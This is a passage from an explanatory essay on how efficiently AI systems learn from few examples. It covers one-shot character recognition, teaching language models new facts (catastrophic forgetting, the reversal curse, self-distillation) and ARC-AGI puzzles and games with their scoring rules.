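Practising one-shot problems gave no advantage over the plain network of 2015 on the original test, and gave worse results with five alphabets. More background data helped a lot. Adding rotated characters cut the prototypical network's error to 6.0%. Another network, which repeatedly compares parts of two images, reached an error of 1.5% by also training on distorted copies. So neural networks could match people at recognition if they had enough earlier characters to learn from. Because recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot, *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) offered a harder replacement.

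The review's other complaint was that researchers had paid much less attention to the rest of the challenge. Some networks could draw new examples, but the strokes were often blurred, or the examples varied too much or too little. Networks had little success inventing letters for a given alphabet, and no new system had attempted all five tasks. The reviewers had designed BPL and so had a stake in this complaint, but it is hard to dispute that a person who learns a letter can also write it.

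*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, which shares two authors with the review, had already made the general argument that people learn quickly because they build models of how things work, and that recognising patterns is not enough. The main ingredients it proposes are compositionality (building new concepts from familiar parts), causality (here, representing how a character came to be drawn) and learning to learn. BPL has all three. Critics mostly objected to building knowledge into the machines. Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind accepted the list of ingredients but wanted machines to acquire their own models with as little hand-engineering as possible. Steven Hansen and colleagues hoped that neural networks could learn to use prior knowledge without built-in compositional structure.

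The results with five alphabets support the claim in *Building Machines* that a strong inductive bias can replace a great deal of data, but they don't show where the bias should come from. BPL's designers built in the assumption that characters consist of pen strokes and trained it on recordings of the pen, while the networks had only images. BPL would also be useless for recognising a cherry pitter, which isn't made by drawing strokes. A network that needs more data but makes fewer assumptions may be better when the data exist.

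### Models from 2025 and 2026

Large pretrained models take the data-hungry approach much further. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, have been trained on enormous amounts of both. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, gave them pairs of Omniglot images and asked whether the two matched. Guessing would score 50%. When the matching image was an exact copy, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 98.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.7%. Their scores fell to 79.7% and 82.6% when it was a smaller copy, and to 75.6% and 76.9% when it was a rotated copy.

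Qiu and colleagues conclude that the two models, both from 2025, rely on familiarity rather than shape. Both scored at least 96% on shrunken handwritten English letters, which fits this conclusion. But both scored only about 68% on rotated handwritten English, below their scores on the unfamiliar scripts, which fits it less well. None of these figures can be converted into a 20-way error rate, because the models never had to match one person's drawing to another's.

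*KamonBench* (2026) compares models with people more closely, using Japanese family crests. Thirty-two people, most of whom knew nothing about the crests, read a short description of some motifs and the ways of modifying and arranging them, then identified these in ten new crests. The task took about ten minutes. On the same material, GPT-5.4 made three errors, and 56% of the people made more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made ten, as many as the worst participant. On a harder task without a human comparison, the models saw five labelled crests and had to write full descriptions of 20 others in Japanese. GPT-5.4 got one right and Claude got none.

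*What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, November 2026) tests which rule a model draws from an example. The test is a visual version of a puzzle by the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a stranger say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can't be sure whether the word means the rabbit, its parts or something else. In the test, the model is shown one invented animal that belongs to a new category and a few that don't, then has to sort new pictures. If the first animal is cat-shaped, furry and striped, and the others include a furry one and a striped one that aren't cat-shaped, the shape must define the category, provided that a single feature does.

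When the instructions said that one feature defined the category, and that it was a shape, texture or pattern, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 88.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 90.4%, where chance is 50%. Both scored substantially lower without this information. The models could apparently apply a suitable inductive bias but often failed to choose it themselves. This conclusion may be slightly too harsh, because without the hint the examples also fit combinations of features, such as "cat-shaped and striped". Some of the lost points may therefore reflect wrong guesses about what the experimenters intended.

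People agree fairly well on which objects a new name applies to. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed 30 people an object with an invented name and then an altered version, and asked whether both could have that name. People and the five models tested were both most sensitive to changes of shape, but the models applied the name to many objects that people rejected. The models, which included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were small or old by mid-2026, so these results may not hold for newer ones.

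Other work suggests that researchers need not always choose between programs and pretrained networks. *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* (2026) describes a system for Bongard problems, puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that separates two small groups of pictures. The system proposes concepts in both ordinary language and code, and it exceeded average human accuracy. Like BPL, it can represent a concept as a program, but it doesn't rely on a program format designed for a single kind of picture.

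Good pretrained features also make few-shot learning much easier. In *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding*, Islam (2026) tested systems on look-alike cars, birds, cats and aircraft with five labelled images of each kind. Fine-tuning part of the network scored 35 out of 100 on average. Keeping the pretrained features fixed and adding a simple classifier scored 71, although Islam chose the best of seven versions using the test images. Much like a prototypical network, such a system has most of what it needs to recognise a new category before it sees the first example.

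### How much experience people bring

The people who took the 20-way test also had earlier experience to draw on. All 40 were adults who could read at least one alphabet and had been drawing since childhood. They had also seen far more letters than BPL. Someone who reads for half an hour a day at 200 words a minute, with five letters to a word, sees about 11 million letters a year. BPL's 30 background alphabets contained 19,280 drawings, 20 for each of 964 characters. But most of the 11 million letters are near-identical printed copies, so they teach much less than their number suggests.

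Children have less experience and still learn quickly. Psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett showed in 1978 that children can form a first link between a word and its meaning after one or two exposures, which they called fast mapping. Children also tend to extend an object's name to things with the same shape rather than the same colour or texture. This bias seems to be partly learned. Linda Smith and colleagues argued in 2002 that toddlers acquire it by learning the names of objects, so the first nouns make later ones easier to learn. Children seem to manage this kind of learning to learn with a modest vocabulary.

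People are therefore one-shot learners only in the sense that they need one example of a new character. A prototypical network is a one-shot learner in the same sense, and by that definition machines had nearly caught up with people by 2019. But people could still use their experience for a wider range of tasks. After years of reading and drawing, a person can recognise a Tagalog letter, copy it, guess its stroke order and invent another letter to go with it. The network learned only to recognise characters, even after tens of thousands of training episodes.

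It is still unclear how much this ability depends on learning to write. In 2015, Lake and colleagues suggested giving the recognition test to infants who can sort things by sight but have not begun to scribble. If these infants did well, knowledge of pen strokes could not be essential for recognising a new character. If they improved only after they began to scribble, that would suggest that people, like BPL, recognise letters partly by working out how to draw them.

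## Teaching a trained network one new fact

A prototypical network can learn a new letter without changing its weights, but a language model has no built-in place for an arbitrary new fact. To store the fact permanently, somebody has to change the model's weights, usually by gradient descent. A single example gives gradient descent little information, as a model with just two weights can show.

### What one gradient step learns

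The model's job is to recognise cherry pitters. Its first input is 1 if an object is red and 0 if not, and its second is 1 if the object has a plunger. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results to get a total *s*, and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Statisticians call this a logistic model. Both weights start at 0, so *s* is 0 and every object gets a probability of 50%.

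The only training example is a red cherry pitter with a plunger, for which the right answer is 1. With the usual measure of error, the slope for each weight is (*p* − 1) × input, or (0.5 − 1) × 1 = −0.5. The learning rate is the fraction of the slope that gradient descent subtracts from each weight. At a rate of 0.1, both weights rise from 0 to 0.05.

The red pitter now gets 52.5%. A red mug and a steel pitter with a plunger each get 51.2%, because training raised the weights on both features equally. Training on the same pitter again doesn't separate the two features, since their slopes stay equal at every step. By the time the red pitter reaches 95%, each weight is about 1.47 and the red mug is at 81%.

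A different example helps at once. Suppose that after the first step we train the model on a red mug, with the answer 0. The weight for red drops from 0.05 to about −0.001. The mug has no plunger, so the second input is 0. That makes the slope for the plunger weight 0, and the weight stays at 0.05.

Many settings of the weights fit the single pitter equally well, a problem called underdetermination. Weights of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all give the pitter 95%. Gradient descent starting from zero arrives at the equal pair, which is an inductive bias, but not a useful one here. A person would guess that the plunger matters, because a tool's colour seldom affects what it does. A large network has billions of weights, so one example leaves far more settings open. Pretraining provides a much better starting point than zeros, but fine-tuning still often takes hundreds or thousands of examples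 to generalise well, according to Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*.

### What a larger step does to older knowledge

A higher learning rate would make the model learn the pitter faster. Suppose the model has already seen many red mugs and kettles, so its weight for red is −2, and has never seen a plunger, so its weight for plungers is 0. It gives a red mug a 12% chance of being a pitter, which is reasonable, but it gives the first red pitter 12% too. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the pitter only to 14%. One step at a rate of 2 raises it to 82%, but also raises the red mug from 12% to 44%. The mug rises because both objects use the weight for red, and the size of the step depends on the error for the pitter, not on how many mugs it took to set that weight.

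Weights of −2 for red and 5 for the plunger would classify both objects correctly, giving 95% for the pitter and 12% for the mug. Gradient descent can find weights close to these if mugs keep appearing in the training data. If it trains only on the pitter, its updates don't account for errors on mugs, so they can undo what the network learned about them.

Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named this problem catastrophic interference in 1989. They taught a small network the sums that involve 1, such as 1 + 4, and then the sums that involve 2. As it learned the second set, it quickly forgot the first. Recent papers usually use the term "catastrophic forgetting".

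Brains face a similar problem. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains solve it with two memory systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records an experience quickly. The neocortex, the folded outer layer, learns slowly, while the hippocampus replays the new experience to it many times among older ones. The researchers illustrated the advantage with a network that already knew some birds and fish. When they trained it only on the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly, it learned fast but lost some of its knowledge of the other animals. When they mixed the penguin in with the others, it learned more slowly but kept most of what it knew.

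The theory fits fairly well with what happens to people with damage to the hippocampus, many of whom can hardly form new memories of events but keep much of what they learned long before. McClelland revised the theory in 2013, after experiments on rats suggested that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information is consistent with what it has already learned. Interference is worst when new facts contradict old knowledge, as in the penguin example.

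A language model has rough counterparts to both memories. Its weights change slowly and retain what the model learns, while a fact placed in its input can be used immediately. The model has no built-in way to move a fact from its input into its weights.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Even when fine-tuning stores a fact, the model may be able to use it in only one way. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name came first in 30 of the facts, and the description came first in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all of which kept the name and description in the same order.

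The model did fairly well on new questions that kept the order. It supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time and the description from the name 50.0% of the time. The second score was lower partly because descriptions are harder to match exactly. When the questions reversed the order, its scores were 0.1% and 0.0%. It also gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so it hadn't even partly learned the reverse.

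This happens for a reason similar to why the mug left the plunger weight at 0.05. The model trains by predicting the next word, so a sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington's name teaches it to produce her description after the name. It never has to produce the name after the description, so training doesn't adjust the weights to do that. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model, whose weights form a table with one block for each direction. Training on the forward facts fills one block and leaves the other at exactly zero.

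The same pattern seemed to appear with real facts. In 2023 GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing personal information. Berglund and colleagues therefore also tested Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and found the same imbalance.

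By 2026 researchers could reduce the reversal curse, but their methods did not make a model store a fact once and use it in both directions, as people seem to. One method hides words in the training sentences and makes the model restore them, so it has to predict the name. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this training works, but that the model probably stores the two directions separately. Reasoning before answering also helps, because the model can propose a name, recall that person's description and check whether it matches the question. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to reason in this way. The model got better at reversed questions, but still did worse than when the facts were in its input.

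### The same facts in the input

Lampinen and colleagues made the comparison directly with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They either fine-tuned it on a set of facts or put the same facts in its input, then asked the same questions. With Berglund's celebrities in its input, the model got nearly all the reversals right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, while guessing among the four choices would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce during training, and these were the wrong answers.

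They also built tests from nonsense words, so that nothing in pretraining could help. One set had a hundred comparisons. For example, it stated that femp are more dangerous than glon, then asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. The model again did better with the facts in its input than after fine-tuning on them, but by a smaller margin. Another set described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversals in this set, perhaps because other sentences provided clues. A model that has learned that birds include eagles may also have read that eagles have wings, which links eagles back to birds. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, both methods had trouble with questions about it.

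In-context learning handles reversals because of attention, the part of a language model that lets each word draw on the words before it. If the input contains the sentence about Daphne Barrington followed by a question about who directed "A Journey Through Time", attention can match the title in the question to the title in the sentence and pick up the name beside it. It makes little difference whether the name or the title came first. The model needed an enormous amount of pretraining text to learn this skill, which it learned because text constantly refers back to itself, but it can now apply the skill to a new fact given in a single sentence.

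This avoids both problems of the two-weight model. Pretraining supplies a better inductive bias than splitting the credit equally, and since the weights don't change, the new fact can't damage old ones.

The disadvantage is that the fact disappears with the input. Even if a harness saves it as a note, something must recognise when the note is relevant. Somebody who knows that a colleague has moved to Lisbon will take it into account when arranging a meeting, booking a flight or choosing a present, but a model with the same fact in a file will do so only if the harness retrieves it each time. Putting more notes in the input doesn't fully solve the problem, because models still overlook information there, as *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) points out. Lampinen and colleagues had to cut their largest sets to an eighth of their size for this reason. *When Does Continual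 Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested methods on several kinds of task in sequence, including financial analysis and facts that change over time, and found that changing only the prompt was insufficient in most cases.

### Moving a fact from the input into the weights

If a model can draw the right conclusions from a fact in its input, developers can have it write them down and then fine-tune it on them. Lampinen and colleagues did this by asking a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to combine each document with the others. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as in-context learning, and often better. The extra sentences contain no new facts about the world, but they vary the things that don't matter, as the red mug does in the two-weight model, so the network no longer has to learn from one example.

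*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) applies the idea to a small library of 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo turned it into 455 million tokens of new text, about 350 times as much, and Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, trained on that text. Each doubling of the new text raised the model's accuracy on questions about the originals by about the same number of points. With all 455 million tokens, the gain was 80% of what the model got from having the source texts available when it answered, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). Plain rephrasing soon stopped helping, so the new text had to present the material in different ways. The method works, but its need for so much rewritten text shows that the underlying training has much poorer sample efficiency than human learning.

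Self-distillation makes the transfer without writing a new library. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question with a worked demonstration, and the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and gradient descent moves the student's probabilities at each word towards the teacher's. After enough questions, the student behaves more as if it had seen the demonstrations.

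This depends on the teacher learning well from its input. In a test of choosing the right software tool for a request, Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese open model, solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% with a demonstration. The teacher's answers also stayed closer to the original model's than those of a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations. The distances were 0.68 and 1.26 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A smaller change should cause less forgetting, and one model did learn three tasks in turn while keeping the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, performance on each task dropped as soon as training on the next began.

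The method isn't dependable yet. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried a related form of self-distillation on a series of tasks in *Denser ≠ Better*. The model forgot more than it did with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and sometimes it collapsed. Because the teacher is a version of the student, it can pick up quirks in the student's answers and pass them back in a stronger form.

### One fact after another

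A useful learner must keep old facts while adding new ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) test this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They wrote twenty invented facts into Qwen3-4B, one at a time, without going back to earlier ones. One fact was that a metal named Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The questions also tested whether the model could apply the facts. One asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, and under strict marking a model got no credit for merely repeating the melting rule.

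When the researchers trained the model repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, it ended up answering only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. When they used 24 varied examples per fact, including questions, consequences and contrasts with common belief, it answered 46%. The model had learned the repeated facts at first, but even right after training it could often state a fact but not apply it, and eight times as many training steps didn't fix this.

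How well the model remembered an old fact depended on how it learned the later ones. In a separate experiment with ten later facts, the model correctly answered 44% to 48% of questions about an earlier fact if the later training was varied, and 8% to 9% if it was repetitive. How it had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. One likely reason, as in the two-weight model, is that identical examples push the weights the same way every time, so the steps add up to a larger change, while the steps from varied examples partly cancel out. O'Neill and colleagues measured a larger change with repetition, but did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of variety itself.

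Some of the forgotten facts were still in the weights. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, a typical statement of that fact kept 69% of the probability it had gained from training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers included a fact the model had learned later, so part of the problem is retrieving the right fact.

Even the better result falls well short of in-context learning. On questions that required applying or combining a fact, Qwen3-4B scored 83% when a similar invented fact was in its prompt, but about 46% on the earlier facts it had stored in its weights. The twenty varied updates also lowered its score on a small mixed test of arithmetic, general knowledge and following instructions from 81% to 62%. The experiment is a harsh test because most of the facts, like the one about the penguin, contradict what the model had already learned. The model is also tiny by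 the standards of late 2026, so the size of the loss may differ in the leading models.

Another approach is to change fewer weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model with 1.3 billion weights an extra memory of a million slots, of which each token uses only a few. When a new fact arrives, they update only slots that the fact uses heavily and ordinary text seldom uses. They score each slot with a formula from search engines:

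score = (slot's share of all uses for this fact) × log((*B* + 1) / (*b* + 1))

Here *B* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison (1,000), and *b* is the number of those batches in which the slot was used. Suppose one slot gets 0.4% of the uses for the new fact and appears in 3 of the 1,000 batches. Its score is 0.004 × log(1001/4), or about 0.022. Another slot gets 2% of the uses but appears in 990 batches, perhaps because it helps with grammar. Its score is 0.02 × log(1001/991), or about 0.0002. The first slot ranks far higher despite getting fewer of the uses for the new fact, so training changes it and not the second slot.

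The researchers then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and tested it on other questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights. With the sparse memory it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea on a smaller model and a medical exam. The model again forgot much less with the sparse method, but it gained only 2.5 points on the exam, compared with 4.6 for LoRA and 5.4 for full fine-tuning.

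Some systems keep new facts in a separate store that the model reads from when it answers, which is closer to how the hippocampus works. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) wrote 200 facts into such a store and retrieved at least 99.5% of them. The test reused the questions with which the facts had been stored, so it showed reliable storage but did not measure generalisation.

Test-time training lets some of a model's weights change while it reads. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast weights, which the model updates for the text in front of it, from slow weights, which stay fixed and determine how it makes and uses those updates. The model can treat each next word as a small training example, so the fast weights come to summarise the text. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to existing language models by using one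 group of their own weights as the fast weights. This may help a model use a long document, but the fast weights belong to a particular text. They are another form of short-term memory unless their contents are transferred to the slow weights, which brings back the problem of interference. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a survey from July 2026, still listed lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems.

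### One mathematics problem, a million attempts

One result seems to contradict all this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems raised the score by the same amount.

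In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a verifier checks each final answer, and gradient descent makes the successful attempts more probable and the others less so. The model isn't shown a solution to copy. In this experiment it made 1,024 attempts at every step, so after 1,400 steps it had learned from about 1.4 million of its own attempts at the same problem.

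One of the most effective problems asks for the wind speed that would produce a given pressure on a sail. Before training, the model could usually do every step except the last, taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. It gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts. The listed answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong, but training with the correct answer worked about equally well. The model can't have learned much mathematics from a problem it could already nearly solve.

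Much of the improvement came from finishing answers and formatting them correctly. Before training, the model often rambled or repeated itself until it ran out of space, and up to 40% of its MATH500 solutions ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it only for stating a final answer in the required format, right or wrong, its score rose to 65.4%, a gain of about 29 of the 37 points. Putting the sail problem and a solution in the prompt, with no training, raised the score to 59.0%. A larger model with 7 billion weights scored 75.4% with the prompt and 79.2% after training on the problem, so in-context learning accounted for most of its gain.

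The training improved more than the model's formatting. The model was solving its training problem almost every time before step 100, but its scores on other problems kept rising for well over a thousand steps. Eventually its reasoning about the sail became gibberish in several languages surrounding a correct calculation, while its work on other problems stayed readable and accurate. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) also reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from training on one well-chosen mathematics problem.

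In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such gains by comparing Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of problems. The training had raised the model's success rate from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from a hard American school contest. The researchers had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' first choices for the next token differed. This affected only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the untrained model begin with this word recovered 35% of the gain.

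These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly elicits an ability the model already has. The untrained model can carry out nearly all the steps of a solution, and training changes a few decisions about how to begin, when to check and what to try next. Changing those decisions still counts as learning, since Zhang and colleagues lost most of the benefit when they replaced the later decisions with simple rules, such as inserting "Wait". Experiments on small models can't rule out that much longer training on many problems builds new abilities.

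Reward can only reinforce answers the model already produces. Of the single problems that Wang and colleagues trained on, the two that helped least were ones where the model almost never gave the answer the verifier required, one because it was too hard and the other because its recorded answer was wrong. Zorvathine is a more extreme case, because a model with no information about the metal is very unlikely to guess that it melts when cooled. Without that guess there is nothing to reward, so someone has to supply the fact.

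## Puzzles and games whose rules are not stated

People can work out many rules from a few examples or by trying things. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether machines can too. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, started the series in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

Chollet defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a learner turns prior knowledge and limited new experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well. If one needed a hundred games and the other needed 44 million, as AlphaZero did, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. The definition resembles sample efficiency, but it also accounts for the learner's prior knowledge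 and how much the new tasks differ from familiar ones.

### Grid puzzles

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input. A grid has up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Suppose the first input has a blue shape of four cells at the top, a red shape of two cells and a single green cell, and the output is one blue cell. The rule could be "blue", "the colour of the top shape", "the colour of the largest shape" or "the colour that covers the most cells". The second input has a blue shape of three cells at the top, a yellow shape of five cells at the bottom and a single red cell, and the output is yellow, which eliminates the first two rules. The third input has two separate green shapes of three cells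 each and a red shape of four, and the output is red. Green covers more cells, so "the colour of the largest shape" is the only one of these rules that still fits. If the new input has a purple shape of six cells and two orange shapes of four and three, the answer is purple.

Finding the rule is easy for people partly because they see touching cells of one colour as a single object. The puzzles rely on such basic expectations about objects and simple geometry, so schooling gives little advantage. The examples can also be used to reject any rule that doesn't fit them all, though a rule that does fit may still be wrong.

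Machines had little success at first. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% that year, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet reported all three models' scores in a statement reposted by Willison (2024), and noted there that o3 had trained on the public puzzles. The best score in the 2024 competition, which allowed much less computation, was 53.5%, and the breakthrough that year was test-time training.

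ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 for the older puzzles. Two researchers at NVIDIA won the 2025 competition with a score of 24.03%, using a model of only 4 billion weights. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competition, put the cost at 20 cents a puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

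*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard. Several agents, all running the same downloadable model, write programs that transform the grids and test them on the examples. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

Part of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened, intentionally or not. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the grids contained only digits, but the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles use. A model with that much practice may solve new puzzles well,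 but its score is then a poor measure of how efficiently it learned.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. On each turn the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and chooses an action. Depending on the game, the actions can include up to five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. The player knows which actions are available, but not what they do or how to win. In one game, cd82, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player must use them to reproduce a small picture shown in the corner.

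The designers excluded letters, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They used automated tests to screen out levels that random play could beat more than once in 10,000 tries, but tolerated some luck on the first level. Later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones.

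Only 25 of the games are public. The 110 private ones are harder and mostly work in different ways, so practice on the public games is of limited use. ARC Prize uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

To check that people could play the games, ARC Prize brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. It paid them $115 to $140 for attending and $5 for each game they completed. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, once each, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level.

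ARC Prize accurately describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by humans, but people often fail to finish them. Its records in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that people finished the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another.

### How the scoring works

The score measures action efficiency, or how few actions a player needs to complete a game it has never seen. Exploring costs actions just as carrying out a plan does, but thinking is free. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the median as the baseline, *h*. An AI that completes the level in *a* actions scores:

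*S* = min(1.15, (*h*/*a*)²)

If the baseline is 20 actions and the AI takes 25, it scores (20/25)² = 64%. With 40 actions it scores 25%. With 10 it would score 400%, but the cap limits it to 115%. (The paper's equation applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text limits a level to 115%.) Official runs stop at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

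Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose an AI scores 115%, 64% and 25% on the first three levels and fails the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or about 21%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6/15 = 40% here. The final result is the average over all games.

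ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median after finding that luck could matter too much. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the cap from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level would no longer spoil an otherwise excellent game. The changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

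A score of 100% is well above what most people achieve, because it requires finishing every level and matching the median result of the people who finished that level. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, all four leading models that ARC Prize tested scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal gives the December results.

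| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Much smaller systems also improved. In a preview competition in summer 2025, the winner scored 12.58% with a network that learned which actions would change the screen and explored as many of them as it could. In December 2026 Tufa Labs won the full competition with 72.56%. Frieder's entry, which scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, ran for nine hours on one graphics chip without internet access. Its agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas.

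### Why the earlier models failed

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays by two models from the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models often saw what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus noticed within six moves that one key rotated the container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the picture in the corner.

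The models also mistook the games for ones in their training data. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and spent its actions testing moves that made no sense.

Completing a level could even reinforce a mistake about the rules. In ka59, the player has to push characters onto targets of matching shape. Opus completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

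Opus tended to settle on a theory of a game too early, while GPT-5.5 sometimes described the right idea but kept returning to others, such as Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5.5's comments came from special runs that prompted it to explain itself more, because it didn't reveal its reasoning in the official test.

OpenAI later offered a simpler explanation for some of this behaviour. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn from a record of its moves and its own brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 screens. A model that loses this much information may well keep going back to Tetris. But lost memory doesn't explain Opus's mistake in ka59, because there Opus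 held on to a wrong belief.

### Does the harness supply the intelligence?

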